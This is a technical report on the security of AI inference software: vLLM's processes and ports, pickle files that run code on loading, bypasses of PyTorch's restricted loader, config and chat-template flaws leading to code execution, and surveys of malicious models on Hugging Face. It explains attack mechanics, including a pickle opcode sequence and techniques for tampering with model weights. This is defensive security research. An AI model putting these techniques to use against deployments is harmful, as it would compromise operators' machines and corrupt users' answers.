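# Security of AI inference infrastructure: model loaders, API frameworks and monitoring tools as routes to compromise

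## The software between a model file and its answers

AI inference infrastructure is the software and hardware that runs a trained AI model and returns its answers. A trained model is stored as a set of files containing numbers called weights. An inference engine, such as vLLM, SGLang or TensorRT-LLM, is the program that loads those files and computes the model's outputs. An inference server combines an engine with the network interface that clients use to reach it. Both rely on ordinary software, including libraries that read files, pass messages between processes, parse web requests and record measurements. A runtime dependency is a library or service that a deployed model needs while it answers requests. A flaw in one can give an attacker control of the whole deployment, even if the model itself behaves well.

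The Australian Cyber Security Centre (2025), together with agencies from seven other countries, divides the AI supply chain into training data, models, software, infrastructure, hardware and third-party services. Runtime dependencies fall mostly under software. They get less attention than data and models, perhaps because most of them are not specific to AI.

### From start-up to answer

vLLM makes a convenient example because anyone can read its code and many projects use it. Majidi, Morovati and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Efficient LLM Serving*, searched GitHub for Python projects that import any of five serving frameworks, and found vLLM the most widely adopted. Suppose an operator starts it on one machine with four GPUs. According to vLLM's *Architecture Overview*, that one command produces six processes: an API server, an engine core and four workers, one for each GPU.

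Each worker loads only its share of the weights, because a model of 405 billion parameters fills about 810 GB, more than any single GPU can hold. Spread over sixteen GPUs, it comes to about 50 GB each. The contents of the model files are determined by whoever published the model, often a stranger on a public repository such as Hugging Face, and by anyone who can write to the storage where the operator keeps the files. Some file formats, including Python's built-in pickle, can carry instructions that run on loading, while a safetensors file holds only a description of the arrays and their numbers. The *Security Policy* of PyTorch, the library underneath vLLM, warns that running an untrusted model is equivalent to running untrusted code.

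vLLM also keeps caches on disk, for instance of compiled GPU code, and loads them without any cryptographic check. Some cache formats can execute code, so the *Security* page of vLLM's documentation advises operators to guard the cache directory as carefully as the installation itself. Code that gets in through a model file or a cache runs with the worker's privileges, so it can access the GPU, the model weights in GPU memory, local files, and environment variables, where operators often put passwords and access tokens.

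Workers that share a model must exchange intermediate results. vLLM does this through torch.distributed, a PyTorch package, even when everything runs on one machine. By default, the package can open a port on every network interface of the host. PyTorch's developers left out authorisation for the sake of speed. According to their security policy, anyone who can reach the port over the network can run any program on the host with all the rights of the account that started PyTorch. This is called remote code execution. Outsiders have no legitimate reason to connect to this port, but only the operator's firewall stops them.

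Larger deployments spread the workers over several machines, often with Ray, a framework that starts and manages processes across a cluster. By design, anyone who can connect to a Ray cluster can run code on any machine in it. vLLM's developers accept this and treat the cluster as a single trust domain. Unless the operator lists exceptions, vLLM's Ray component copies nearly every environment variable from the main process to workers on the other machines, including Hugging Face tokens and cloud storage keys.

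The engine core sends the workers their tasks. It runs the scheduler, which picks the requests for each step, and manages the KV cache, the stored intermediate results that save the engine from recomputing earlier text. The API server exchanges messages with it through ZeroMQ, a messaging library. The two run as separate processes for speed. When the vLLM developers introduced the design, they explained that one step of a small model on an H100 GPU can take as little as 5 milliseconds, so web handling on the CPU becomes a noticeable delay. Untrusted text from users reaches the engine core only after the API server has processed it. But the core manages the state of every user's request at once, and receiving its messages is another point at which a program turns bytes back into objects.

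The API server is where strangers come in directly. It uses FastAPI, an API framework: the library that receives web requests and hands them to the right function. (FastAPI itself stands on another library, Starlette.) The server splits the text into tokens and loads any images, audio or video, with eight threads for media by default. Two things in this step deserve attention:

- A request can contain a link in place of a picture, and the server will fetch it. Without a list of permitted domains, a user can supply an address inside the operator's own network, such as the cloud metadata service, which commonly hands out credentials. This is server-side request forgery, or SSRF.
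- Small inputs can become very large ones. A client may submit a compressed array of a few hundred bytes that expands into hundreds of gigabytes, so vLLM caps such arrays at 2 GiB by default.

An operator can set an API key, but it protects only paths that begin with /v1, /v2 or /inference. Without a key, anyone who can reach the same port can still use /invocations to run the same model, or /pause to stop it from generating for everyone.

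For this reason the developers recommend putting a reverse proxy in front of the engine to forward only the paths that the operator has listed. Many organisations use a gateway, such as the popular LiteLLM, which sits between applications and several models. The developer aulendurforge documents a small, typical gateway that checks each client's key against a hashed copy, presents a separate internal key to vLLM, and records token counts. A gateway shields the engine, but it accepts requests from the same untrusted clients and holds the keys to every model behind it, which makes it a better target than any single engine.

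Monitoring tools record what the system does. Prometheus collects measurements such as request counts, and OpenTelemetry produces traces, which record each request's path through the system and often include the prompt and answer. These tools are installed with the engine. vLLM (2026) lists both among the 69 direct dependencies of version 0.21.0, and NVIDIA's *Package Index* for its gpt-oss-120b serving container includes a Prometheus client, the OpenTelemetry add-on for FastAPI and the ZeroMQ library. Text from untrusted users reaches the monitoring tools indirectly, but it may stay there long after the engine has dropped it from memory.

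### Three groups of components

Serialisation turns objects in memory into bytes, and deserialisation turns those bytes back into objects. Model loading and messaging both depend on deserialisation, so it makes sense to group them together.

| Group | Examples | Bytes from outside | What an attacker gains |
|---|---|---|---|
| Serialisation | pickle, cloudpickle, msgspec, safetensors | Model files, adapters, caches, messages between processes | The engine's own account, the GPU, the environment variables |
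| Web interface | FastAPI, Starlette, LiteLLM | Requests, headers, media and links from any client | Prompts in transit, client keys, and at a gateway the keys to every model |
| Monitoring | Prometheus client, OpenTelemetry | Copies of requests and answers | Stored conversations, access to the monitoring service |

The table groups ZeroMQ with serialisation because ZeroMQ only carries bytes, and the danger comes from how the receiver decodes them. The table leaves out tokenisers, video decoders and GPU kernels, which also handle input and can fail.

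Publicly disclosed flaws are often in the web interface. Dong, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Hunting Vulnerability Variants in AI Infra*, collected 251 flaws from 18 projects that people use to train, serve and orchestrate models. Among the patterns that recurred across projects, the most common was exhaustion of a serving API's resources (16 cases), followed by access control bypasses (13), SSRF (11) and unsafe deserialisation of models (9). SSRF affected the most projects, seven. *LLM-Enabled Open-Source Systems in the Wild* (2026) reports a different order for a wider class of software. Its 295 security advisories included 24 cases of code injection and 22 each of command injection and unsafe deserialisation. The ranking depends on which projects a study counts. Both lists, though, consist of weaknesses that web developers have known for decades, and the study of advisories found no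 implementation weakness peculiar to language models. *Towards Demystifying and Repairing LLM-in-the-Loop Vulnerabilities* (2026) also finds that most flaws in the ecosystem are conventional, but that those in which the model itself forms part of the attack are more often critical.

### Runtime and training dependencies compared

Training software has many of the same dependencies as inference software, but one difference is where the input comes from. A training team chooses its data and starts its own jobs on a cluster that needs no public port, while a public inference server has to accept input from strangers. The difference is smaller when a training tool has a web page. In LLaMA-Factory, a popular tool for adapting models, a user could enter the location of an adapter (a small file of changes to the weights), and the tool loaded the file with PyTorch's loading function without a safety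 check. Dong and colleagues then found the same flaw in ms-swift, another training tool, where it was reached through a different chain of calls.

Inference servers are also harder to take down for repairs than training machines, which a team can rebuild between runs. An inference server stays up for as long as customers want answers, and every restart interrupts someone. In the hyperscale service that *Enhancing reliability in AI inference services* (2025) covers, operational steps or automatic recovery resolved most serious incidents without code changes. These measures can end an outage, but they do not remove a security flaw, which usually requires new code or at least a new configuration.

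Inference software is not easy to update. vLLM 0.21.0 requires exactly PyTorch 2.11.0, so an operator who wants a repaired PyTorch must wait for a vLLM release that supports it, or override the requirement and test the combination themselves. vLLM also changes quickly. It had fifteen releases between 20 January and 15 May 2026, and a later version, 0.34.0, contains 1,061 commits from 412 contributors, according to vLLM's *The High-Throughput and Memory-Efficient inference and serving engine for LLMs*. Upgrades can also remove features an operator needs. vLLM's release notes from September 2026 list the removal of ten model architectures and a video decoder. Old flaws also persist, sometimes in code that vLLM depends on. OSV's *CVE-2026-48746* (2026) records a weakness in the web layer beneath vLLM that let callers bypass vLLM's key check in every version from 0.3.0, released in January 2024,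 until 0.22.0. Training teams can update more easily because they can freeze their software for one run and update it before the next.

*Security pre-notification policy for vLLM project* (Sidhpurwala, 2025) announced that the project would tell selected parties about security flaws early, at that time only distributors of open-source operating systems. A company that runs vLLM directly from the project learns of a flaw at the same time as attackers.

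A training cluster holds the data set, the intermediate versions of the model and often permission to publish the final one. An inference server also holds the weights, along with users' prompts and answers, the keys that clients present, and credentials for whatever storage and tools the model can reach. It is hard to say which set of secrets is more valuable, but the inference server's is closer to the public internet.

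The effect of a compromise differs most. An attacker who tampers with training can change the weights, and the change travels with every copy of the model. An attacker who takes over a server need not touch the model file at all, and can read or rewrite answers while the weights on disk still match their published checksum. There are several ways in which this can happen:

- vLLM accepts plugins that add web routes, though only ones that the operator names. Nothing stops a plugin from registering a path that already exists, so a malicious one can silently replace the function that answers chat requests.
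- In certain ranking deployments of vLLM, the worker stored intermediate results under an identifier that the caller supplied. A second caller who reused the identifier could interfere with the first caller's results, as GitLab's *Advisories for Pypi/Vllm package* describes.
- Clients may label an image with an identifier of their own. If two clients use the same label for different images, the image that arrives first serves for both.

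Ordinary bugs suggest that people might not notice if an attacker altered a model's answers. In *A First Look at Bugs in LLM Inference Engines*, Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) examined 929 bugs in five engines and found that over 35% had symptoms other than a crash, such as wrong or garbled output. These bugs were accidental, but an attacker who altered answers on purpose would have a reason to keep the server running normally.

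### Inference engines inside training

Training and inference both use PyTorch and Ray, so a flaw in either tool affects both stages. Reinforcement learning mixes the stages much more thoroughly. The model generates answers to a batch of prompts, a program scores them, and the trainer adjusts the weights to make high-scoring answers more likely. Generating the answers is inference, and trainers use ordinary inference engines for it.

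A "training" cluster of this sort also spends about half its time or more running a serving engine to generate outputs. In *Seer*, Qin, He and colleagues (2025) measured three production workloads at Moonshot AI, a Chinese AI company, and found that generation took 63%, 84% and 87% of each iteration, with the highest share for Kimi-K2. Their system generates with vLLM and trains with Megatron. *Rollout Efficiency in Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning Large Language Models* (2026) reports 49% and 58% for two workloads, from a smaller measurement over the first 60 steps with a 32-billion-parameter model.

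Training pipelines commonly include an inference engine. Dong and colleagues found vLLM integrated into six of seven leading training frameworks, judging by file names in the frameworks' repositories. According to vLLM (2026), most popular reinforcement-learning frameworks run the trainer and engine side by side under Ray. The engine in such a pipeline may be old. *EfficientRollout* (2026), a June study, used vLLM 0.11.2, which was released in November 2025, although seventeen newer versions had come out by mid-May.

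After each training step, or every few steps, the engines need the new weights. *Native RL APIs in vLLM* (Hao, Hegde and colleagues, 2026) describes the standard way to deliver them. The trainer opens a channel to the engines once, then for each update it signals the start, sends the weights and signals the end. Unfinished requests can pause during the update and resume afterwards. In a trial with the model GLM-5.1, sixteen eight-GPU machines ran inference and another sixteen ran training, and the system stayed stable for more than 100 steps.

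This convenience creates a web address, /update_weights, at which someone can replace a live model. According to vLLM's *Weight Transfer*, the address works only in development mode, which the security page tells operators never to enable in production. But the security page does not mention that the address is limited to that mode. Its February 2026 edition, vLLM's *Security*, did not list the address, and the September edition lists it among the paths that need no key. Because the two documents disagree, an operator would do well to test the server directly.

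If an attacker controls the engine during reinforcement learning, a runtime compromise is largely a training compromise too. The trainer learns from the engine's answers, so altering them can alter the weights, which are distributed with every copy of the model. This is a fairly direct inference from the design.

### How flaws get numbers and scores

When a researcher reports a flaw to vLLM, a team of maintainers confirms it, prepares a fix and publishes an advisory on GitHub, according to vLLM's *Vulnerability Management*. Most such flaws receive a CVE number, which identifies them in a public list of known software flaws, and a CVSS score, which rates their severity from 0 to 10.

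The score is calculated by formula from a short list of properties. OSV's *PYSEC-2026-2016* (2026), an entry in a public database, gives 7.5 to a flaw in multi-machine deployments of vLLM, in which the main machine opened a ZeroMQ port on all its network interfaces. The formula takes into account that an attacker can reach the flaw over a network, that the attack is not complicated and requires no login or user action, and that the harm stays within the affected component. That harm is high for availability and nil for confidentiality and integrity. The entry's title begins with "Data exposure", but a companion entry, OSV's *GHSA-9f8f-2vmf-885j*, explains that the data leaked through the port was of no use to an attacker.

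OSV's *PYSEC-2026-2021* (2026) describes a flaw in which one web request with an enormous header can exhaust the server's memory. It has the same properties and the same base score, 7.5, as the ZeroMQ flaw, but the base score doesn't account for an operator's firewall. The header flaw is much more urgent for most operators because the request goes to the port they opened for customers, while the ZeroMQ flaw requires access to an internal port that a firewall should block.

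A CVE can cover behaviour that the software's maintainers do not consider a fault. Tenable's *CVE-2024-48063* describes remote code execution in PyTorch's distributed features and includes a note that multiple parties dispute the entry because the software works as its developers intended. Under PyTorch's policy, neither loading an untrusted model nor leaving a distributed port open counts as a vulnerability. CVE counts may therefore never include some of the most dangerous behaviour in the stack.

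### What each kind of evidence can show

Analyzing a file format can show what a file can do when a program opens it, but not how often anyone abuses that ability. Researchers can measure frequencies by surveying repositories, and error rates by testing scanners and loaders, but only for the samples they choose. A code review can show that an input could cause damage in a particular version of the software, but it rarely shows how many real deployments are exposed.

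Experiments on running servers are closer to real conditions. *Continuous Discovery of Vulnerabilities in LLM Serving Systems with Fuzzing* (2026) uses fuzzing, which means sending a program many generated inputs and watching for failures. Failures found this way are real, at least in the configuration tested. Internet scans count the servers that respond to outside requests but do not always show what protects them. Decoys such as *InferD* (2026), which imitates inference software, record what visitors attempt but miss attackers who recognise a decoy or are targeting a particular victim. Only reports of real compromises prove that an attacker succeeded, and the victims and security companies behind these reports choose what to publish.

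## How loading a model file can run an attacker's code

A trained model consists mostly of numbers, which should be harmless to read from a disk. The danger comes from the other data saved with them, which includes the arrays' names and shapes, the model's settings and sometimes whole Python objects. Many projects save all of this with pickle because it comes with Python and can store almost any object. Python's manual page for the format, *pickle*, carries a prominent warning to unpickle only data you trust.

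### Pickle files are programs

A pickle file is a list of instructions for a small interpreter, which Python runs whenever it loads the file. The interpreter keeps its values on a stack, where instructions add or remove items at the top. Most instructions only build data. To load a list, for instance, the interpreter puts an empty list on the stack, adds the items above it, and moves them into the list. When it reaches the STOP instruction, it returns the top item.

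Two instructions can go beyond building data. GLOBAL imports a Python module and fetches a function or class from it by name, and REDUCE calls that function. Here is a sequence that prints one word:

| Instruction | What the interpreter does | Stack afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| GLOBAL builtins print | Imports the module "builtins" and fetches its print function | print |
| MARK | Places a marker | print, marker |
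| STRING 'hello' | Adds a piece of text | print, marker, 'hello' |
| TUPLE | Gathers everything above the marker into one group of arguments | print, ('hello') |
| REDUCE | Calls print with those arguments and keeps the result | None |
| STOP | Returns the top of the stack | (empty) |

Loading this file returns None, Python's empty value, because the print function has no result. The word appears on the screen while the file is still loading. An attacker would replace print with a function that runs operating system commands. Even GLOBAL without REDUCE is risky, because importing a Python module executes the code in it.

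This behavior follows from pickle's purpose, which is to rebuild objects of any class, including classes that the file's author wrote. To rebuild such an object, Python has to find the class and call something that constructs the object. Python calls classes and ordinary functions in the same way, so an instruction that can construct any object can also run any function. A single call can pass a complete Python program, as text, to a function that executes it. The attacker's code can therefore use loops, conditions and arithmetic, which the pickle interpreter itself lacks, according to Trail of Bits, a security company.

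Programmers sometimes load a file and then check that the resulting object has the expected type. Trail of Bits' *Never a dill moment* (2021) shows why this check doesn't stop an attack. The company used its own tool, Fickling, to insert a print call into a pickle file containing a short list. When Python loaded the file, it printed the message and then returned the original list unchanged. A type check would have run after the inserted code and found an ordinary list.

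Inserted code can alter the model instead of attacking the machine, so that the harm falls on the people who use the model. Trail of Bits' *Exploiting ML models with pickle file attacks* (2024) describes this technique, called Sleepy Pickle. The company's earlier article noted that such code could first check the time of day or the host's name. A model could then load cleanly on a test machine and change only in production.

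Python's manual suggests signing pickle data to detect tampering. Signing is useful between two machines that trust each other, but a signature only proves who made a file, so a stranger's signed file can still be unsafe.

### PyTorch's restricted loader

PyTorch's normal file format uses pickle for only a small part of its contents. According to PyTorch's *Serialization semantics*, the save function writes a ZIP archive that stores the raw numbers in separate files and the instructions for assembling them in a pickle file, data.pkl.

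PyTorch's developers kept this format and wrote a stricter interpreter for it, which programmers select with weights_only=True. When the interpreter reaches GLOBAL, it looks up the requested name in a list of permitted functions and classes, and stops with an error if the name isn't there. It never imports a module on a file's instruction, so the print sequence above would fail at its first line. The initial list, in PyTorch's *Add `weights_only` option to `torch.load`*, was short and allowed basic Python types such as numbers, text, lists and dictionaries, along with PyTorch's own array types.

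For several years programmers had to turn this protection on themselves. In *BC-Breaking Change*, mikaylagawarecki announced that it would become the default in version 2.6, but promised only an incremental improvement in safety, and cited an incident in which a ByteDance intern had hidden code in model checkpoints to attack a training cluster.

That modesty was justified, partly because users can undo the restriction. When an older file fails to load, the error message suggests either switching the restriction off or adding the missing function to the permitted list. It includes a warning to do either only for a trusted source, but users usually just want the model to work. An environment variable, TORCH_FORCE_NO_WEIGHTS_ONLY_LOAD, also removes the restriction from every call that does not explicitly request it. Operators should check that this variable is not set on their inference servers.

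The stricter interpreter has also had flaws. In April 2025, GitHub's *GHSA-53q9-r3pm-6pq6* (2025) disclosed that a model file could run commands even when loaded with weights_only=True, a setting PyTorch's security page had treated as safe. OSV's *CVE-2025-32434* (2025) rates the flaw 9.3 out of 10 and lists every PyTorch version up to 2.5.1 as affected.

This undid a fix in vLLM. GitLab's *CVE-2025-24357* (2025) records that vLLM's loader had opened weights downloaded from Hugging Face without any restriction. In January 2025 the developers added `weights_only=True` to fix this, but three months later GitLab's *GHSA-ggpf-24jw-3fcw* (2025) reported that the fix did not work with PyTorch versions before 2.6.0. An operator who promptly installed the corrected vLLM could still have been exposed through an older version of PyTorch.

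A different kind of flaw became public in January 2026. NVD's *CVE-2026-24747* (2026), an entry in the US government's vulnerability database, describes a file that could corrupt memory in the restricted loader and perhaps run code as a result. Positive Technologies' *Facebook · Pytorch · CVE-2026-24747* traces this to two missing checks. The loader applied an instruction for filling dictionaries to objects that were not dictionaries, and it accepted arrays whose declared size did not match their data. A list of permitted functions does not prevent this attack, because the attack doesn't need a forbidden function. PyTorch 2.10.0 fixed the flaw, so vLLM 0.21.0, which requires PyTorch 2.11.0, has both fixes.

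PyTorch's documentation now says that the restriction reduces the opportunities for remote code execution. It doesn't protect against files designed to exhaust a machine's resources, and the developers warn that memory corruption may still be possible. Even a file that loads correctly can produce an array of out-of-range indices into another array, which cause problems only when later code uses them.

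### The design of safetensors

Hugging Face's safetensors format does away with instructions altogether. A file has three parts in a fixed order:

1. The length of the header, as an eight-byte number.
2. The header, written in JSON, a common text format for structured data.
3. The numbers themselves, one array after another.

For a file with two square arrays of 1,024 by 1,024 numbers, the header would look like this:

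```
{"weight1": {"dtype": "F32", "shape": [1024, 1024],
             "data_offsets": [0, 4194304]},
 "weight2": {"dtype": "F32", "shape": [1024, 1024],
             "data_offsets": [4194304, 8388608]}}
```

F32 means each number takes four bytes, so each array fills 1,024 × 1,024 × 4 = 4,194,304 bytes. The offsets give the start and end of each array within the third part of the file. The program reading the file can check that every array begins where the previous one ended and that its length agrees with its shape. An attacker can put false values in the header, but no field makes the program import or call anything.

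In March 2023, EleutherAI, a non-profit research group, hired Trail of Bits to examine the library that reads and writes safetensors files. *EleutherAI, Hugging Face Safetensors Library Security Assessment* (Dahlgren, Hussain and colleagues, 2023) reports two person-weeks of work on one version of the source code. The reviewers read the code by hand, ran automated analysis tools, and generated random arrays to confirm that saving and reloading returned the same data.

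The reviewers made ten findings: three of medium severity, three low, three informational and one undetermined. None would let a safetensors file run code. The most interesting was that the library did not compare the offsets with the file's size, so anyone could append extra data and the file would remain valid. An attacker could therefore build a polyglot, a file that is valid in two formats at once. One program might load a harmless safetensors model from the file while another loads a malicious Keras model from it. The reviewers demonstrated the technique by publishing their report as a PDF that is also a ZIP archive containing four example polyglots.

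A related problem is that JSON readers handle duplicate names differently. If a header contains the same array name twice, Hugging Face's library rejects the file, Python's standard JSON reader keeps the last entry, and a popular Go reader keeps the first. A security check written in one language could therefore approve different weights from the ones a server written in another language loads.

By late April Hugging Face had resolved nine of the ten findings. The library now rejects files with extra data at the end. The developers addressed the JSON problem by improving the documentation, although the reviewers had suggested dropping JSON from a later version of the format. The remaining finding concerned zero-size arrays, which the developers had to keep allowing because PyTorch produces them.

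One finding concerned a script that converts PyTorch files to safetensors. The script had to load a pickle file to convert it and did so without restriction, so any malicious code in the model would run during conversion. The reviewers did not know whether Hugging Face ran the script on its own servers, and they left the severity undetermined. The fix added a warning and a request for confirmation.

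EleutherAI's *Audit shows that safetensors is safe and ready to become the default* announced that the audit's results allowed EleutherAI, Hugging Face and Stability AI to move towards safetensors as the standard format for saved models. Converting models to the format remained a weak point, however. *Silent Sabotage*, by the security company HiddenLayer, reported that an attacker could hijack any model submitted to Hugging Face's online conversion service, and could use the service to propose malicious changes to any repository on the platform. Loading a safetensors file cannot run code, but an attacker who controls the machine that writes the file can still tamper with the model inside it.

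### Configuration files that lead to code

Safetensors protects only the weights. A model repository usually also has a configuration file, config.json, which gives the number of layers and similar settings. Some repositories also include Python code for unusual model designs. Transformers, Hugging Face's library for downloading and running models, executes that code only if the user sets trust_remote_code=True. Many organisations forbid this setting and believe that is enough to remove the risk.

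Pluto Security's *One Line. Zero Warnings. Full Compromise* describes a way around it, now numbered CVE-2026-4372. It takes four steps:

1. Transformers reads config.json and copies every field onto an internal object, including fields that only the library's own code should set.
2. One of these internal fields selects the code that computes attention, the operation by which a language model relates the words in a text to one another.
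3. If the value has the form "owner/repository", Transformers takes it to be the address of a package of attention code on Hugging Face.
4. The library downloads that package and imports it, which runs whatever Python code the owner put there.

The trust setting doesn't affect any of these steps. An attacker needs a free account, a package and a model whose configuration has one extra line. The developers had foreseen some of the danger, since the library removed the internal field when it wrote a configuration file and overrode a similar public field when it read one, but it didn't remove the internal field when reading.

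The flaw affected versions 4.56.0 to 5.2.x, which spanned 187 days, and exploiting it required the optional kernels package. Pluto Security counts about 232 million downloads of the vulnerable versions in that period. The kernels package had only about 1.7 million downloads, which is a better guide to how many installations an attacker could have reached. Automated systems account for an unknown share of both numbers. Whether the same file would compromise an inference engine depends on whether the engine builds the model with Transformers or with its own code.

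Hugging Face released a fix on 4 March 2026, ten days after receiving the report. Version 5.3.0 ignores the dangerous field and a similar one, and requires trust_remote_code=True for attention packages from outside an official collection. But the release notes mentioned the problem only in a single line about kernels, and the public CVE entry didn't appear until 24 May, when vulnerable versions still made up about 23% of weekly downloads. Pluto Security objects that blocking two named fields still lets a file set every other field, and would prefer a list of the fields that a file may set.

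Later disclosures lend the objection some support. OSV's *CVE-2026-5241* concerns LightGlue, a model that Transformers supports. When loading it, Transformers 5.2.0 applied the trust_remote_code value from the downloaded config.json to a nested part of the model, even if the user had set it to False. An attacker could therefore override the user's choice by editing that file. In July, Infosecurity Magazine's *Bugs in Hugging Face Diffusers Bypass Custom Code Safeguard* reported that Zafran Security had found three more bypasses of the same setting in diffusers, Hugging Face's library for diffusion models.

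### A check that disappears

vLLM had a similar weakness, CVE-2026-41523, in its support for cross-encoders. These are models that read two texts together and score how well they match. The configuration of such a model can name an activation function, a simple mathematical function that vLLM applies to the raw score. vLLM turns the name into a working function by importing the module in which it should be found, and then calls it.

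The developers knew that importing whatever name an untrusted file supplied was dangerous, so they added a check that the name begins with "torch.nn.modules.", the part of PyTorch where activation functions belong. But they wrote the check as an assert, a Python statement meant for catching programmers' mistakes during development. Python discards every assert before the program starts if an operator selects optimised mode, using the option -O or the environment variable PYTHONOPTIMIZE. The import then still works, without the check and without any message that it is missing.

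vLLM's advisory, reprinted in Corgea's *vLLM*, says an attack requires a victim to load a malicious model with a cross-encoder design on a server running in optimised mode. The advisory classes the result as arbitrary code execution, but the attacker supplies only a name and no arguments. The server must therefore already be able to import something that does harm when Python imports it or calls it without arguments. OSV's *CVE-2026-41523* (2026) gives the flaw a severity score of 7.5 and rates the attack as complex, which seems fair.

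The advisory suggests fixing this with an ordinary "if" statement that raises an error, since Python keeps those in every mode. NVD's *CVE-2026-41523* lists 0.22.0 as the first safe version of vLLM and several Red Hat products as affected. The advisory adds that about twenty places in vLLM call the same import function, which does no checking itself, so each relies on the surrounding code to reject bad names.

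### Chat templates

A language model receives a conversation as one long text, with markers that show who is speaking. Each family of models uses different markers, so publishers include a chat template that arranges the messages correctly. Templates are small programs with loops and conditions, usually written in the Jinja2 language. Jinja2 has a sandboxed mode that limits what a template can do with Python objects. Outside that mode, a template can start from a harmless object and reach functions that run commands.

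SGLang rendered some templates without the sandbox. According to CERT/CC, which coordinates the disclosure of software flaws, an attacker could exploit this by putting a malicious template in a GGUF file. GGUF is a binary format that stores a model's weights and settings, including the template, in one file. The attacker's code runs after the model has loaded, when a request reaches the reranking endpoint, which sorts documents by their relevance to a query. An operator who watches a new model only while it loads would miss the attack. The Hacker News (2026) credits the researcher Stuart Beck with the discovery.

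INCIBE's *CVE-2026-5760* (2026), from Spain's national cybersecurity institute, gives the SGLang flaw a severity score of 9.8. Scores that high normally go to flaws that an attacker can exploit without any action by the victim, but this one requires someone to load the attacker's model. The vLLM assert flaw also requires a victim to load a model, which lowers its score. The two scores are therefore a poor guide to which flaw an operator should fix first, though the SGLang flaw, unlike the vLLM one, works without an unusual Python setting.

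### Errors in the programs that read binary files

A model file that contains no code can still do damage if the program that loads it has a bug. Binary formats such as GGUF contain many counts and lengths, which the program uses to calculate how much memory to set aside. An attacker can choose values that make the program miscalculate that amount.

One of the medium-severity findings in the safetensors review concerned how the library checked an array's size. The library multiplied the number of items in the array by the size of each item, and compared the result with the space the array occupied in the file. Computers commonly store such results in 64 bits, which can hold values only up to 2⁶⁴ − 1, and larger results wrap around to start again from zero. If a header declares an array of 2⁶² four-byte numbers, the true size is 2⁶⁴ bytes but the computed size is zero, so an array that occupies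 no space in the file would pass the check.

The consequences depend on the programming language. The safetensors library is written in Rust, which checks each access to an array, so the program would stop with an error when it tried to use the missing data. That could take a server down, but it would not give the attacker control. In C or C++, which many fast parsers use, the same mistake can let a program read or overwrite memory beyond the array, and a skilled attacker can sometimes use this to run their own code. Safetensors now checks for this overflow.

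### What analysis of a format can prove

The argument for safetensors applies to every possible file, because the format has no way to refer to a function and a program that follows it correctly never gets one to call. This protection doesn't depend on recognising malicious files, as pickle scanners must. The argument for PyTorch's restricted loader is weaker, because a pickle file can still request function calls. Its safety depends on which functions the loader allows and how each one handles hostile arguments.

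That argument depends on the word "correctly". The safetensors format was the same before and after Hugging Face fixed the overflow, so studying the format alone would not have revealed the error. Reviewers find such errors by reading and testing code, and they can't show that they found them all. Dahlgren and colleagues caution that their findings are not a comprehensive list. They also found that the core library contains no "unsafe" code, the kind that Rust exempts from its memory checks, so an error they missed is much less likely to let an attacker take over the machine. A C++ program that reads the same format would not have that protection.

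The argument also applies to only one file. In Pluto Security's attack, the harmful line was in config.json, so the model could have had flawless safetensors weights. Weights can also be harmful if someone has trained or edited them to make the model give bad answers. No analysis of the format will detect that, because good and bad weights are equally valid arrays of numbers.

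## Surveys of model repositories and tests of scanners and safe loaders

How dangerous pickle is in practice depends on how many people still use it and how often attackers exploit it. Researchers have measured both on Hugging Face, which hosted 2.7 million models in April 2026 according to *PickleFuzzer* (2026).

### How much of Hugging Face still uses pickle

Three surveys looked at popular repositories. Casey, Santos and Mirakhorli (2024), in *A Large-Scale Exploit Instrumentation Study of AI/ML Supply Chain Attacks*, examined the 4,023 most downloaded repositories and identified each model file's format from its bytes. Kellas, Li and colleagues (2025), in *PickleBall*, identified formats by file extension and covered every repository with at least 1,000 downloads a month. Qin, Li and colleagues (2026), in *DITTO*, used a similar download threshold but included only repositories less than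 a year old.

| Survey | Date | Sample | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Casey and colleagues | March 2024 | 22,834 model files | 59% in formats the survey calls unsafe |
| Kellas and colleagues | March 2025 | 16,661 repositories | 44.9% contain pickle |
| Qin and colleagues | Created July 2025 to June 2026 | 10,023 repositories | 9.3% contain pickle |

The three percentages measure different things, so they don't establish a steep decline. The 59% is a share of files, and it includes formats such as NumPy and ONNX. The ONNX attack in that survey worked only because the loading script ran text from the file's metadata. Pickle-based formats alone account for about 8,600 files, or 38%. The 9.3% excludes all older repositories, many of which people still download. It best reflects what publishers do now, while the 44.9% better reflects what users were downloading in early 2025.

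Downloads of repositories that contain pickle rose from 500 million to 2.1 billion a month in the two years to March 2025. About 1.7 billion of those were for repositories that also had a safetensors copy, and download counts don't show which copy a program opened. Some of the pickle files hold training settings rather than weights. Kellas and colleagues found small extra files of this kind, which inference engines don't need, with fine-tuned versions of Llama 4, Qwen 3 and DeepSeek-R1.

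PyTorch's restricted loader can open most models that are published only as pickles. Kellas and colleagues were able to analyse 1,426 of the 1,500 most popular repositories that had only pickle models. In 219 of them (15.4%), at least one file used a function that the loader forbids. Many of these functions came from ordinary libraries such as NumPy. The 219 repositories had 79.6 million downloads in a month, so many people have a reason to turn the restriction off. The popular text-analysis library flair turns it off for its users in its own loading function.

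### What the malicious files do

*Models Are Codes* (2024) describes the largest search, which covered more than 705,000 models and found 91 malicious ones, about one in 7,700. Some opened a reverse shell, a connection from the victim's machine that lets the attacker run commands on it. Others stole credentials or collected information about the system.

Casey and colleagues loaded 12,973 files inside a container and recorded what each one did. Their tool raised 86 alarms, and 14 of those files turned out to be malicious when they read them by hand:

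- Nine opened a reverse shell, using identical code but different addresses.
- Three opened a web browser, printed a message and removed a trace of having done so.
- One listed the files in a folder.
- One printed "pwnd!".

The last five look like tests of the technique. The nine reverse shells could be real attacks, but a researcher demonstrating a reverse shell would write much the same code, and the file doesn't show who controlled the machine receiving the connection. Every count of malicious models has this problem, because security researchers upload test files to the same site that attackers use.

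Ohayon, Gilkarov and Dubin (2026), in *SafePickle*, assembled five clearer cases, files that they consider working malware. Four came from an incident that the security company ReversingLabs documented in February 2025. Someone had deliberately corrupted the pickle data so that scanners would fail but the harmful code would still run. The fifth had the import list of an ordinary scikit-learn model but ran an operating system command when loaded. *I Don't Care How You Hide It, I Care What You Do* (2026), a study of run-time detection, reported four more real samples to Hugging Face.

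Vendors' numbers are far higher. Protect AI's *4M Models Scanned* (2025) reports 352,000 "unsafe/suspicious" issues in 51,700 models. The company doesn't say how many of these scanner alerts it confirmed as attacks.

### Why lists of forbidden functions fail

Most scanners read a pickle file without running it, collect the names of the functions it would import, and compare them with a list of dangerous ones. Hugging Face's main scanner, PickleScan, and Protect AI's ModelScan both work roughly this way.

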